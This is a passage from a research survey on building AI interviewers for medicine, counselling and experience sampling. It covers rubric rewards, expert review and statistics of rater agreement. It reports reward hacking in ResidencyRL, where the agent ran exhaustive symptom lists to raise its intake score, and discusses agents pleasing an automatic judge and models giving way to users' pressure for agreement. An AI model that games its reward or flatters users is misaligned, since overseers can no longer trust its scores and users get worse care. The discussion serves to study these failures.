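The fullest example of training an interviewer on a rubric is *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026), which researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published in August 2026. They trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct medical consultations by text. Each consultation could run to 60 messages, whereas earlier systems such as Doctor-R1 had trained on conversations of about ten turns. The agent could also make eight tool calls to submit a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes.

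Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash played the simulated patients, using more than 57,000 generated case files. One file describes Wendi, who is 33 and has swollen lips. She is polite but answers briefly, and she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. The pill is lisinopril, which she began two weeks earlier and which is causing the swelling, but a general question about her medical history won't reveal this. In 2,583 adversarial cases, some patients played down an emergency, resisted going to hospital or kept up a deception over several turns.

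When a consultation ended, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it on 26 criteria in six groups, with the patient's file as a reference.

| Group | Weight | Number of scores | What the judge assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | 6 | urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 1 | accuracy and ranking of the possible diagnoses |
| Intake | 1/9 | 4 | social history, medication and past illness, symptoms, exposures |
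| Communication | 1/9 | 3 | relationship, gathering information, responding to emotions |
| Documentation | 1/9 | 9 | accuracy, organisation and other qualities of the notes |
| Style | 1/9 | 3 | natural questioning, no repeated questions, a proper conclusion |

All but one of the scores ran from 1 to 5. The exception was a pass-or-fail check for repeated questions. A score *s* on the five-point scale became (s − 1)/4, so that 1 counted as 0 and 5 counted as 1. The reward was then

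reward = 3 × (weighted average of the six groups) − penalties

Total penalties were capped at 3, so the reward ranged from −3 to 3. The agent lost 2.0 for inventing clinical information and 3.0 for recommending something harmful to that patient. In adversarial cases, it also lost 2.0 for omitting a critical screening question and 3.0 for missing a red flag (a sign of possible danger). System penalties covered badly formatted tool calls, failure to end the consultation properly, and excessive length.

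The weights penalize safety errors far more than an incomplete interview. Suppose the agent scores 4 on every criterion for diagnosis and management and earns half the available credit in the other four groups. Its reward before penalties is 3 × (5/9 × 0.75 + 4/9 × 0.5), or 1.92. Omitting one critical screening question lowers the reward to −0.08, while raising the social-history score from 1 to 5 adds only 0.08.

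Training used GRPO, the method described earlier that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt was a complete consultation with the same patient and received a single reward.

The intake, communication and style criteria assess the interviewing most directly and make up a third of the positive reward. Good questions also raise the score indirectly, since an agent that never learns the name of Wendi's pill may miss the diagnosis. A research interview has no correct diagnosis, so a rubric for one would have to rely much more on judgements of the questions themselves.

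### Results on the training rubric

Liévin and colleagues tested the agent on 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases that it had not seen. In the adversarial cases, the share of consultations with a good diagnostic score rose from 81.0 to 88.0 percent after training. The agent missed red flags in 31.5 percent of these cases, down from 45.5 percent, and omitted critical questions in 43.5 percent, down from 65.5 percent. It underestimated urgency about as often as before. In the ordinary cases, its social-history score rose from 1.31 to 2.64, which is still poor on a five-point scale.

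These figures come from the same judge and rubric that supplied the reward. They show that the agent learned to earn that reward, but its scores would also have risen if it had only learned to impress the judge. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their tests on other material as the main evidence.

They also tried putting five high-scoring consultations from the training run into the original model's instructions, without training it. The model's score for complete history-taking rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trained agent scored 0.62. Consultations with the examples were longer than the trained agent's, at 22.3 turns against 19.9. The history-taking scores again came from the training rubric, so the comparison probably favours the agent trained on it.

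### The blinded comparison

The stronger evidence comes from board-certified physicians, who compared consultations by the trained and original models without knowing which was which. Other clinicians had designed the cases, and both models used instructions and tools that developers had tuned for the original. Liévin and colleagues excluded three cases because of simulator problems, leaving 97 comparisons. The physicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6 percent of them, preferred the original in 10.3 percent and called the rest ties.

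This result is stronger evidence than a higher rubric score because the physicians' choices played no part in the reward. A habit that fooled only the model judge would not have helped the agent here. The physicians could also object to problems the criteria didn't mention. In one case, a patient demanded surgery for a fistula, an abnormal channel in the body, that she had diagnosed herself. The original model accepted her account, but the trained agent questioned it until she admitted there was no fistula. It also kept asking whether she might be pregnant, although she avoided the question. A reviewing physician singled out that persistence as important for safety.

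The trained agent's advantage was largest in how completely it gathered information, where the physicians preferred it in 90.7 percent of cases. They called 62 percent of cases ties on empathy and tone. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that training made the medical interviews more thorough than that patients would find the trained agent easier to talk to. The patients were simulated, and the physicians compared the agent with an earlier version of itself, not with a human doctor.

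Results on outside tests with a known diagnosis were also positive but weaker. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated consultations, accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Checking the automatic rater against clinicians

Liévin and colleagues used the same 97 cases to check a model judge against the physicians. For each case, they subtracted the judge's score for the original model from its score for the trained model. The median difference was 0.61 points where the physicians preferred the trained model and 0.31 where they did not. The judge's scores therefore reflected some of what the physicians valued.

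It also gave the trained agent higher scores in cases where the physicians didn't prefer it. Liévin and colleagues think this bias probably arose because training had optimised the agent for similar automatic scores. There were only 12 such cases, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but its direction suggests that measuring progress with the kind of judge that supplied the reward may overstate it.

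The check used a rubric written separately for each case, not the 26 criteria in the training reward. It therefore supports the general approach of judging consultations with Gemini, but doesn't establish that the training reward matches physicians' judgement.

The researchers found one clear case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Without a penalty for length, the agent went through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of asking questions that would test a likely explanation. The intake criteria probably encouraged this, because an agent that asks about everything is unlikely to miss a topic. The researchers added a penalty that starts at 0.1 at 30 turns and reaches 1.0 at 40. The median consultation still grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training, and some continued past 30.

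Liévin and colleagues argue that improvement across so many tests is evidence against pure reward hacking. The physicians' preferences make that argument convincing for this agent. But training was short, and the researchers leave open whether the rubric would remain a good guide if training continued much longer. Several of the automatic scores were already close to their maximum, which leaves a judge little room to distinguish good consultations from better ones.

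### Rewarding the reasoning before the reply

*MIThinker*, published in June 2026, applies scored criteria to the thinking behind a counsellor's reply. A small model writes a private note on the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and chooses a motivational interviewing strategy. A larger model uses the note to write the reply.

Counselling transcripts don't record what the counsellor was thinking, so the researchers had a language model reconstruct it. They gave the model real replies from 110 high-quality sessions and asked for reasoning that could have led to each one. They kept a reconstruction only if GPT-4o's reply came closer to the counsellor's actual words with it than without it. This produced 31,444 reconstructions. Experts in motivational interviewing checked 60 of them and judged more than 70 percent of their content accurate on average.

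The small model first learned to imitate these notes, then trained with GRPO on the sum of the format, counselling behaviour and reasoning rewards described earlier. The counselling behaviour reward is higher when the strategy and interpretation of the client in the model's note match those in the reconstructed notes. Of the three rewards, this one depends most on real counselling practice, but only indirectly, because a language model reconstructed the notes by guessing what counsellors were thinking.

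The researchers tested the system on simulated clients and used a classifier to code the replies. When GPT-4o wrote the replies from plain instructions, it made 0.28 reflections per question. With notes from the model trained only by imitation, this rose to 1.11, and the three-part reward raised it to 1.17, which is above the proficient level but well below the expert level. Most of the improvement came from imitation, so the result only modestly supports the reward.

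The same test shows why passing a threshold can mislead. When Yang and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4o, 97.9 percent of its questions were open, far above both the expert threshold of 70 percent and the 52.1 percent for good human counsellors. But the agent made only 0.76 reflections per question, while the counsellors made 1.28. A reward based only on the share of open questions would rank the agent above the counsellors it was meant to resemble.

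### Criteria that nobody wrote

The main objection to rubrics, which Baldo and colleagues raise in defence of preference models, is that they reward only what their writers thought to include. ResidencyRL provides an example. Oncologists reviewed 100 of the trained agent's consultations about cancer, a field it had not trained on, and compared them blind with the original model's. They found that the trained agent took more targeted histories but repeatedly asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis and make their answers less complete.

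None of the 26 criteria specifically covers asking several questions at once, although asking one at a time is among the most basic rules of interviewing. When the agent asked several, the simulated patients answered only the first, so it probably missed some information during training, but evidently not enough to make it stop.

Once somebody notices the fault, a rubric is easy to fix. The team could add the missing criterion in an afternoon, much as the length penalty deals with exhaustive questioning. A team with a preference model would have to collect new comparisons in which experts reject double questions, and the model might still learn the wrong pattern from them. But a model judge that follows its rubric isn't asked to report problems the rubric leaves out, and in this case oncologists had to read transcripts to find the fault.

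A new criterion can also create a new loophole. Suppose a rubric for Descriptive Experience Sampling rewards asking one question at a time, avoiding praise and staying with the moment of the beep. An interviewer could earn full marks by asking "What, if anything, was there at the moment the beep sounded?" in every turn. The experts would then need a criterion about repetition, and perhaps another if the interviewer found a way to exploit that one. Liévin and colleagues suggest improving the judge alongside the agent during training, but they still consider outside checks by clinicians necessary because an agent and its judge can develop the same blind spots.

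## Using expert review to design the interviewer without training it

When experts point out a problem, as the oncologists did with double questions, a designer can respond by changing the interviewer's instructions, without collecting preferences or training it.

The case for working this way is strongest when few people have mastered the interview method. An instruction such as "find the moment before you ask what was in it" applies to every interview the system will hold, whereas a score of 2 applies to only one reply. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) calls collecting preference data from experts tedious and expensive, even though its experts were counsellors, who are fairly plentiful. If only a handful of people can judge the work, they probably can't provide the thousand or more hours that preference training might need. They could specify what an interviewer should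 notice, and in what order, in much less time. The experts can then read and correct the instructions, and the developer can keep them when a better model comes out.

Descriptive Experience Sampling fits this description well. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, a participant hears about six beeps over roughly three hours, describes those moments in an interview within 24 hours, and repeats the procedure on four to ten days. Reply B in the brother example is a version of the question that opens every such interview. Carmon and colleagues write that studies rarely have more than ten participants because few people can conduct these interviews. In July 2026 they described an AI interviewer that they and Hurlburt had developed for the method in five phases.

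### From imitation to a written framework

Hurlburt and his colleagues have published several hundred hours of their interviews. In the first phase, the team told a language model to read this corpus and interview in Hurlburt's style. When it interviewed volunteers, the model strayed from the moment of the beep, missed unclear descriptions, accepted answers too easily and tried to please people. One likely reason is that a transcript records what Hurlburt asked but not what he had noticed in the previous answer.

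In the second phase, the team and Hurlburt analysed the complete corpus and wrote those judgements down as a fixed series of steps for the interviewer to work through before it speaks.

In the third phase, *transcript replay*, the team gave the AI interviewer the participants' turns from real expert interviews and compared the strategy it chose with what the human interviewer had done at the same point. Where the two differed, the team revised the system. After one revision, the AI interviewer established when something happened before exploring what it was like.

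Replay saves a scarce expert's time, because the expert's decisions are already in the transcripts. But the recorded answers respond to the human interviewer's questions, so replay can't show whether the AI interviewer would have reached the same point with its own questions. The framework also came from the complete corpus, which presumably included the replayed transcripts. Carmon and colleagues write that revision eliminated the early divergences, but they give no rate of agreement, and a rate from these transcripts would probably overstate the system's performance.

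In the fourth phase, Hurlburt reviewed the system's own interviews. In the fifth, the team tried the interviewer on simulated participants and on researchers from inside and outside the project. This pilot exposed problems that replay had not.

None of the five phases trained the interviewer's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. An expert read recorded transcripts, and people revised the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the model receives with every message. The expert's judgement went to a designer, whereas the reward loop turns it into a score that the model is trained to increase.

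### Four stages before each question

Each message from the participant triggers one call to the model, which reasons through four stages before it writes the next question.

In the first stage, the model classifies the message as a description of experience, small talk, or a question about the study. It scores only the descriptions, using three dimensions about the moment and eight about the experience.

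| Dimension | What the model checks |
|---|---|
| Leading-edge clarity | Does the description stay at the instant of the beep? |
| Before/after separation | Has the participant kept later reflection apart from what was there? |
| Sequence clarity | Is the order of events clear? |
| Modality clarity | Is the form clear, such as inner speech, an image or a feeling? |
| Interpretive unpacking | Has the participant explained vague words such as "thinking"? |
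| Concrete detail | Are there particulars, such as exact words or a place in the body? |
| Source clarity | Did the participant experience this, or only know or infer it? |
| Coherence | Do the parts of the description fit together? |
| Metaphor specificity | Has the participant put figures of speech into literal terms? |
| Salience | Is it clear what was central and what was marginal? |
| Separability | Was this one experience or several at once? |

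These scores rate the participant's description, whereas a rubric for a reward would rate the interviewer's question. The interviewer uses low scores to identify what still needs clarifying.

For each dimension, the model picks from a short list of named categories instead of choosing a number. The categories are ordered from best to worst, and each has a fixed place on the scale. Another label covers messages that contain nothing to judge. For leading-edge clarity, the categories might run from "a single instant" to "spread over several minutes" (these names are invented). A designer can check "spread over several minutes" against the participant's words, but could do little with a score of 0.3 alone. Carmon and colleagues also say categories keep the scoring consistent, although they report no comparison with raw numbers.

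In the second stage, the model updates a record of the experience with three headings: confirmed at the beep, uncertain, and ruled out. New information starts as uncertain and moves only when the interview has clearly established it. In the third stage, the model chooses one to three weak dimensions to work on. Early in the sampling, it gives priority to those concerning the moment. If several attempts on one dimension bring no improvement, the model has to change its approach, move to another dimension, or accept that the matter is finished. This rule should prevent the model from asking a participant the same question six times.

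In the fourth stage, the interviewer produces a single question in the participant's own words. The bans on praise, on confirming the participant's interpretations and on leading questions apply here. A wellbeing rule overrides all four stages. If a participant seems distressed now, and isn't just reporting an unpleasant moment, the interviewer has to pause the method and gently offer to stop.

### "Fluency is not access"

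At every turn, the model also judges the participant's *access*, meaning how directly they are in touch with the experience rather than just talking about it. The interviewer asks no questions to improve this judgement, but uses it to decide how hard to probe and how tentatively to phrase things. It follows the rule that "fluency is not access", so a confident report counts as low access until it contains concrete detail and the participant has at least roughly located the moment.

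Under the rule, "I was thinking about my brother" shows low access. The sentence, though fluent, reports no particular words, image or sensation, and it could describe the instant of the beep or the whole preceding minute. The interviewer therefore makes a rough entry under "uncertain" and asks reply B, "What, if anything, was there at the moment the beep sounded?" An interviewer that took the sentence at face value would record a thought about the brother as established and ask what the thought was, or, like reply A, ask about the brother himself.

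If the participant answers, "I was saying 'ring Tom' in my head, just as it went off," the exact words and the timing raise the access judgement, so the interviewer can confirm the entry and ask how the words were present. If the answer is instead "I guess I'd been worrying about him all morning," the hedge and the long time span keep access low, and the interviewer has to return to the moment in different words. Following up the worry itself would be a detour in Descriptive Experience Sampling, though many interviewers would do it because the second answer reveals more about the participant's relationship with the brother.

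Earlier research with the method explains the distrust of the word "thinking". *What goes on in the resting-state?* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2015) describes a participant who felt fidgety and noticed the dark grey of a piece of plastic. Without training in the method, she would very likely have reported thinking that she wanted to move and thinking about the plastic, although neither experience was a thought.

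### How far the expert's approval goes

Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewer reflects one practitioner's style. Hurlburt is the obvious person to review it, but his approval isn't an independent test because he helped to design the framework. He also usually works with other interviewers. In *Investigating Multiple Streams of Consciousness* (Fernyhough, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2018), he and one to four colleagues interviewed each participant. One of the group wrote up the moments, the others commented, and they recorded any disagreement they couldn't resolve. The AI interviewer has no colleagues who might catch its assumptions during an interview.

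The evaluation was also qualitative. Nobody has yet compared the AI interviewer with experts conducting the same kind of interview, which Carmon and colleagues name as their next step. As an example of what such a comparison could look like, Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to either a human interviewer or an AI interviewer, a small open model working from instructions. The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions per interview and drew out about 65 percent more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few participants they couldn't rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

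Their human interviewers were trained but not expert, whereas a trial of Carmon and colleagues' system would need people who have mastered the method. It would also need a measure of success other than word count, because the worried answer about the brother would add words while taking the interview away from the beep.

If the AI interviewer matched the experts in a trial, that would show it can carry out the method, but not that its reports are true. McKelvie (2018), in *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?*, points out that even a properly conducted interview is only an attempt to describe the experience faithfully.

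### Instructions against trained habits

A more practical objection is that the instructions have to counteract habits the model acquired in training, on every turn of every interview. Carmon and colleagues concede that they spent much of their design effort getting the model to question people where it would otherwise have agreed with them. A model trained to interview might not need constant correction.

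Recent measurements suggest that instructions can make models much less likely to give way when users press for agreement or praise. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight current models talk for ten turns with simulated users who applied this pressure. With an ordinary system prompt, the models gave way in 26 to 64 percent of the conversations designed to test this. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced the rate for every model, from 64.4 to 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Pulipaka and colleagues also see no established way to remove the habit by training.

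The prompt raised Gemini's rate of failing to acknowledge what users had disclosed about themselves from 5.5 to 41.8 percent in the conversations that tested for it. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, avoided this problem on the four models that received it, but Gemini's sycophancy rate was then 24.9 percent. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Participants in Descriptive Experience Sampling seldom demand agreement, so these exact rates won't carry over to them. The timing of the failures is more worrying for interviews because 94 percent came after the model's first reply. A check of opening questions would miss most lapses of this kind.

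Instructions can also fail because the model applies them badly. Louie and colleagues let counsellors talk to a simulated patient and praise, criticise or rewrite its replies, and a language model turned each comment into a written principle. This automates the step that Carmon and colleagues did by hand. In a pilot, 55 of 276 replies by GPT-4 didn't follow the principles or didn't make sense in the conversation. The model had trouble following the principles when there were many, and it applied some where they didn't belong, such as showing hesitation at encouragement when nobody had offered any.

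Louie and colleagues responded by adding a check before each reply. The model turns the principles into yes-or-no questions, decides which ones apply, and rewrites the reply if any answer is no. Checked replies followed the principles better than unchecked ones in 35 percent of comparisons and worse in 5 percent. An interviewer could check for praise and double questions in the same way, though its replies would be slower.

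### Strategies extracted from demonstrations

If an expert has no time even to comment, a developer can have a language model extract the strategies from recorded interviews. *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning* (Xie, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) did this with five expert dialogues and no training. In one, a client who has stopped smoking says he still craves it, and the therapist replies, "It's something that's always on your mind." The model's first attempt offered ways to manage cravings. A second model rated this as too different from the therapist's reply, so a third wrote a strategy to acknowledge the struggle in one sentence and not jump to solutions. With that instruction, the next attempt was close enough, and the system stored the strategy with a description of the situation. In later conversations, the system looks up the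 ten most similar situations and picks one strategy to follow.

GPT-4 with these strategies avoided directing, advising or informing the client in 94.4 percent of its coded behaviours, compared with 71.8 percent for the best version without them and 81.7 percent for the experts. It also made about 135 complex reflections for every simple one, while the experts made 2.3. Xie and colleagues count a higher ratio as better, but GPT-4 almost never simply repeated what a client said, so it was no longer imitating these experts. Mistral, a weaker open model, couldn't follow the strategies consistently and improved little with them.

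In one of the published strategies, the therapist advises a hesitant client about risks before asking whether the client wants more information. This looks like the unrequested advice that motivational interviewing discourages, and an expert reviewing the list could remove the strategy.

Separate strategies also give little guidance on the order in which to use them. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts whole sequences of moves from transcripts of persuasion and price negotiation, and favours the sequences that most reliably ended in success. In simulated bargaining, its agent reached a deal in 57.5 percent of cases, against 49.5 percent for the next-best method. An interviewer also needs to know what to ask first, but an interview doesn't end in a sale or a donation, so a developer would need another way to tell which sequences had worked.

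*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea of asking experts at all. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and distilled a three-step guide for responding to pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations and had it infer a guide from what expert tutors had written. GPT-4o's replies to new mistakes scored 0.25 points higher out of 10 with the inferred guide than with the interview-based one. Human novices also wrote higher-scoring replies with the inferred guide.

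However, GPT-4o did the scoring, and it rated its own guided replies 0.68 points above the expert tutors' replies. The clearest gain over the experts' guide was in how caring the replies were, and the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Two of the inferred steps are to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. That may be good advice for tutoring a child who has got a sum wrong, but in an interview about the moment of a beep it would bring back the praise in reply A.

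Some of Hurlburt's practices are easier to demonstrate than to state, which is a reason not to rely only on what experts say about their own work. Carmon and colleagues therefore drew their dimensions from the transcripts as well. Hurlburt then checked the result, and he would have recognised a step such as "end with encouragement" as foreign to his method.

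## Do experts agree enough to supply a reward?

Carmon and colleagues relied on one expert, so they had no disagreements between raters to resolve. A developer who hires a panel will usually find that its members give the same reply different scores. The developer can correct for an expert who scores everything a point lower than the others, but a single reward cannot satisfy two experts who want the interviewer to do different things.

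Expert agreement differs widely between published studies, in large part because the experts saw different replies and the researchers calculated different statistics. Three psychiatrists who rated AI replies about mental health hardly agreed at all, while three therapists who compared pairs of counselling replies agreed on most pairs.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies to which two experts give the same score. It is misleading when nearly all the scores are alike. Suppose two experts each score the same 100 replies, giving 95 of them a 4 and the other five a 2, but no reply gets a 2 from both. They agree on 90 of the 100 replies but not on any of the bad ones, which they were asked to find.

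The formula for the intraclass correlation (ICC), the statistic that Jörke and colleagues used for their coders, is:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

Each V is a variance. V_replies is the variation that the experts share, because they all score the same replies higher than others. V_raters comes from some experts scoring more harshly than others, and V_rest covers everything else, including careless scores and one expert's dislike of one reply. An ICC of 1 means that all the variance comes from differences between replies. Researchers often call values below 0.40 poor and values of 0.75 or above excellent.

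Krippendorff's alpha starts from the disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The usual version of alpha for numerical scores squares the difference between two ratings, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. To calculate the disagreement expected by chance, the researcher imagines shuffling all the scores among the replies. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative when the experts differ more than shuffled scores would. A common rule is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

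In the example with 90 percent agreement, both the ICC and alpha are about −0.05, because two experts who gave out that many 4s at random would have agreed about as often.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of expert disagreement over AI replies. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

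Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing where they differed. They then scored the replies independently, without knowing which model had written each one. Each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview afterwards.

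| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
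| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC across all factors was 0.269, so only about 27 percent of the variation in a single psychiatrist's scores reflected differences that all three agreed on. Agreement was highest for active listening, the factor closest to interviewing skill, but its ICC was still well below 0.40.

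Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement in points, as the average distance of a reply's three scores from their mean. It was 0.602 for replies to users with hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal users and 0.566 for those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest, at 0.14 of a point. A developer would most want a firm standard for replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

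The paper describes the scale for the two harm factors in two contradictory ways. In the rubric the psychiatrists saw on screen, 5 means no foreseeable harm. But in discussing the results, Jafari and colleagues treat a high score as more harm and conclude that Rater C saw the most danger. The rubric's direction is much more plausible, because all three psychiatrists averaged around 4 or higher. On the reversed scale, this would mean that ordinary chatbot replies regularly threatened serious injury. The paper's overall averages also combine all eight factors as if a high score were always good.

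If the scores are read as the rubric defines them, Rater C was the most lenient of the three about harm and the strictest about most other things. Raters B and C had similar overall averages, 3.76 and 3.64, but gave the same score in fewer than a third of their comparisons. Neither pattern fits the idea that the raters shared one standard and differed only in how severely they applied it.

### The dispute over boundaries

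The boundaries factor concerns how clearly a reply states what an AI can and can't do, and whether it recommends professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92 percent. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

The interviews explain the gap. Rater C gave a reply a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. Rater C considered the reminder essential because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom the user might consult. Rater A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

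Each psychiatrist's judgements reflected a broader outlook. Rater A put safety first and asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided active harm generally passed, even if it offered little. Rater B cared most about whether the person would stay in the conversation and seek help, and so could fail a reply that was safe but cold. Rater C looked for attention to the user's culture and stage of development, and marked down replies that assumed a particular background.

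Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and had not misunderstood the task. The interviews support this for boundaries, but the rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. It defines a score of 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role together with a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI meets half of each description, so the rubric doesn't settle the question on which the two psychiatrists differed.

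The negative alpha for boundaries also needs a different explanation from the paper's. It came from a large difference in the psychiatrists' overall scoring levels, whereas Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. Alpha can be negative even when experts rank replies identically. If one expert gives three replies 4, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 2 and 3, alpha is −0.36 and the ICC is 0.14, because the two-point gap between the experts is large compared with the differences between replies. The study found the same combination of a negative alpha and a slightly positive ICC, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, weakly, to rise and fall together.

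No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. The psychiatrists also had to judge single replies while knowing almost nothing about the users, and Rater B said that two raters might imagine different people receiving the same reply.

### Why other panels seem to agree

The three therapists who checked 200 pairs from PRMB, the counselling test described earlier, did agree. They chose the original counsellor's reply in 86, 92 and 94 percent of pairs. Zhou and colleagues add that all three made the same choice in 84 percent of pairs, and that the majority chose the counsellor's reply in 96 percent. These figures imply that the therapists were unanimous for the counsellor in 80 percent of pairs, split two to one for the counsellor in 16 percent, and unanimous for the other reply in 4 percent.

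This agreement was easier to reach because the reply meant to lose always contained a deliberate fault. The researchers removed obviously poor replies and those of very unusual length, so the choices weren't trivial. Still, each pair had an intended answer, and the therapists could not declare a tie. The result shows that therapists can recognise a planted fault, but not whether they would agree about two competent replies.

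Jafari and colleagues used the ordinary output of four capable models, so the replies varied much less in quality. Less variation lowers the ICC even when raters disagree no more. If the same psychiatrists had disagreed exactly as much over a set of replies with three times the shared variation in quality, their ICC would have risen from 0.27 to about 0.53. GRPO compares several replies that one policy has written to the same remark, and these will often be close in quality, so the psychiatrists' task is the more realistic of the two for training.

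Alpha also depends on how the choices are recorded, so a reported alpha is hard to interpret without knowing what it compares. Zhou and colleagues report percentages rather than alpha, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If the counsellor's reply came first in half the pairs, and each therapist's choice is recorded as the first or second reply, alpha is about 0.79. Recording the same choices as the counsellor's reply or the faulty one lowers alpha to about 0.37, because almost every answer then falls in one category and chance alone would produce high agreement. The first calculation suits this task better, because the therapists were choosing between two replies rather than sorting them into good and bad.

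Narrow score ranges also explain the impressive agreement among experts in *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform where an AI interviewer gives people practice for job interviews. Ten experts, from fields including human resources and language assessment, scored four question plans, four follow-up questions and four feedback reports on three criteria each, making 360 ratings. When scoring the same question plan on the same criterion, no two experts differed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

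However, the plans averaged 4.62 out of 5. If experts use only 4 and 5, they will always be within one point of each other, even if they choose at random. Wen and colleagues report no ICC or alpha, and with four examples of each kind, an estimate would be very imprecise.

The average ratings are more useful than the agreement figures. The experts gave the follow-up questions 4.65 for relevance but only 3.28 for how much they depended on the candidate's answer and 3.13 for diagnostic depth. The panel as a whole evidently found the follow-ups too shallow, which a designer can act on. But a reward requires the experts to agree on which of two specific follow-ups is better.

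### What averaging can repair

The usual response to disagreement is to average several experts' scores. If the differences between experts are random, some score too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the ICC of one:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With three raters and an ICC of 0.269, the formula gives 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Solving it for k shows that reaching 0.75 requires nine raters (8.2, rounded up). For the boundaries factor alone, which has an ICC of 0.087, it requires 32.

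Using nine psychiatrists would be expensive but possible. However, the formula assumes that each expert's score is the right score plus an error independent of the other experts' errors. If the experts hold different standards, adding raters makes the average more repeatable without making it more correct. The average then reflects the mix of outlooks in the panel, and it would be different if the panel had more psychiatrists like Rater C.

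On boundaries, for example, when Rater A gives a reply 4 and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which is not how either psychiatrist judged it.

Averaging ratings from experts who disagree could teach the interviewer a bad habit. Suppose an expert in Descriptive Experience Sampling gives reply A, the friendly one about the brother, a 2 and reply B a 4, while a counsellor who values affirmation gives A a 4 and B a 2. Both replies average 3, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. A third reply that offers brief praise and then asks about the beep might get 3.5 from both experts, and so receive the highest reward. Training would then teach the interviewer to praise briefly, although even brief praise is against the rules of Descriptive Experience Sampling.

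### Calibration and adjudication

More training for the experts can help a great deal, at least when the rubric also becomes clearer. Clinicians rated simulated conversations in two rounds for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes the first round, in which 15 clinicians received limited training and used a rubric that did not separate its options clearly. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57 percent of the time.

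*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, for which the team revised the rubric and split it into a form with 30 specific items. Six clinicians trained and calibrated with the form, and three of them rated each of 90 conversations. Alpha was 0.77, and pairs of clinicians differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17 percent). The conversations, clinicians, form and training had all changed since the first round, so the results don't show how much each change affected agreement.

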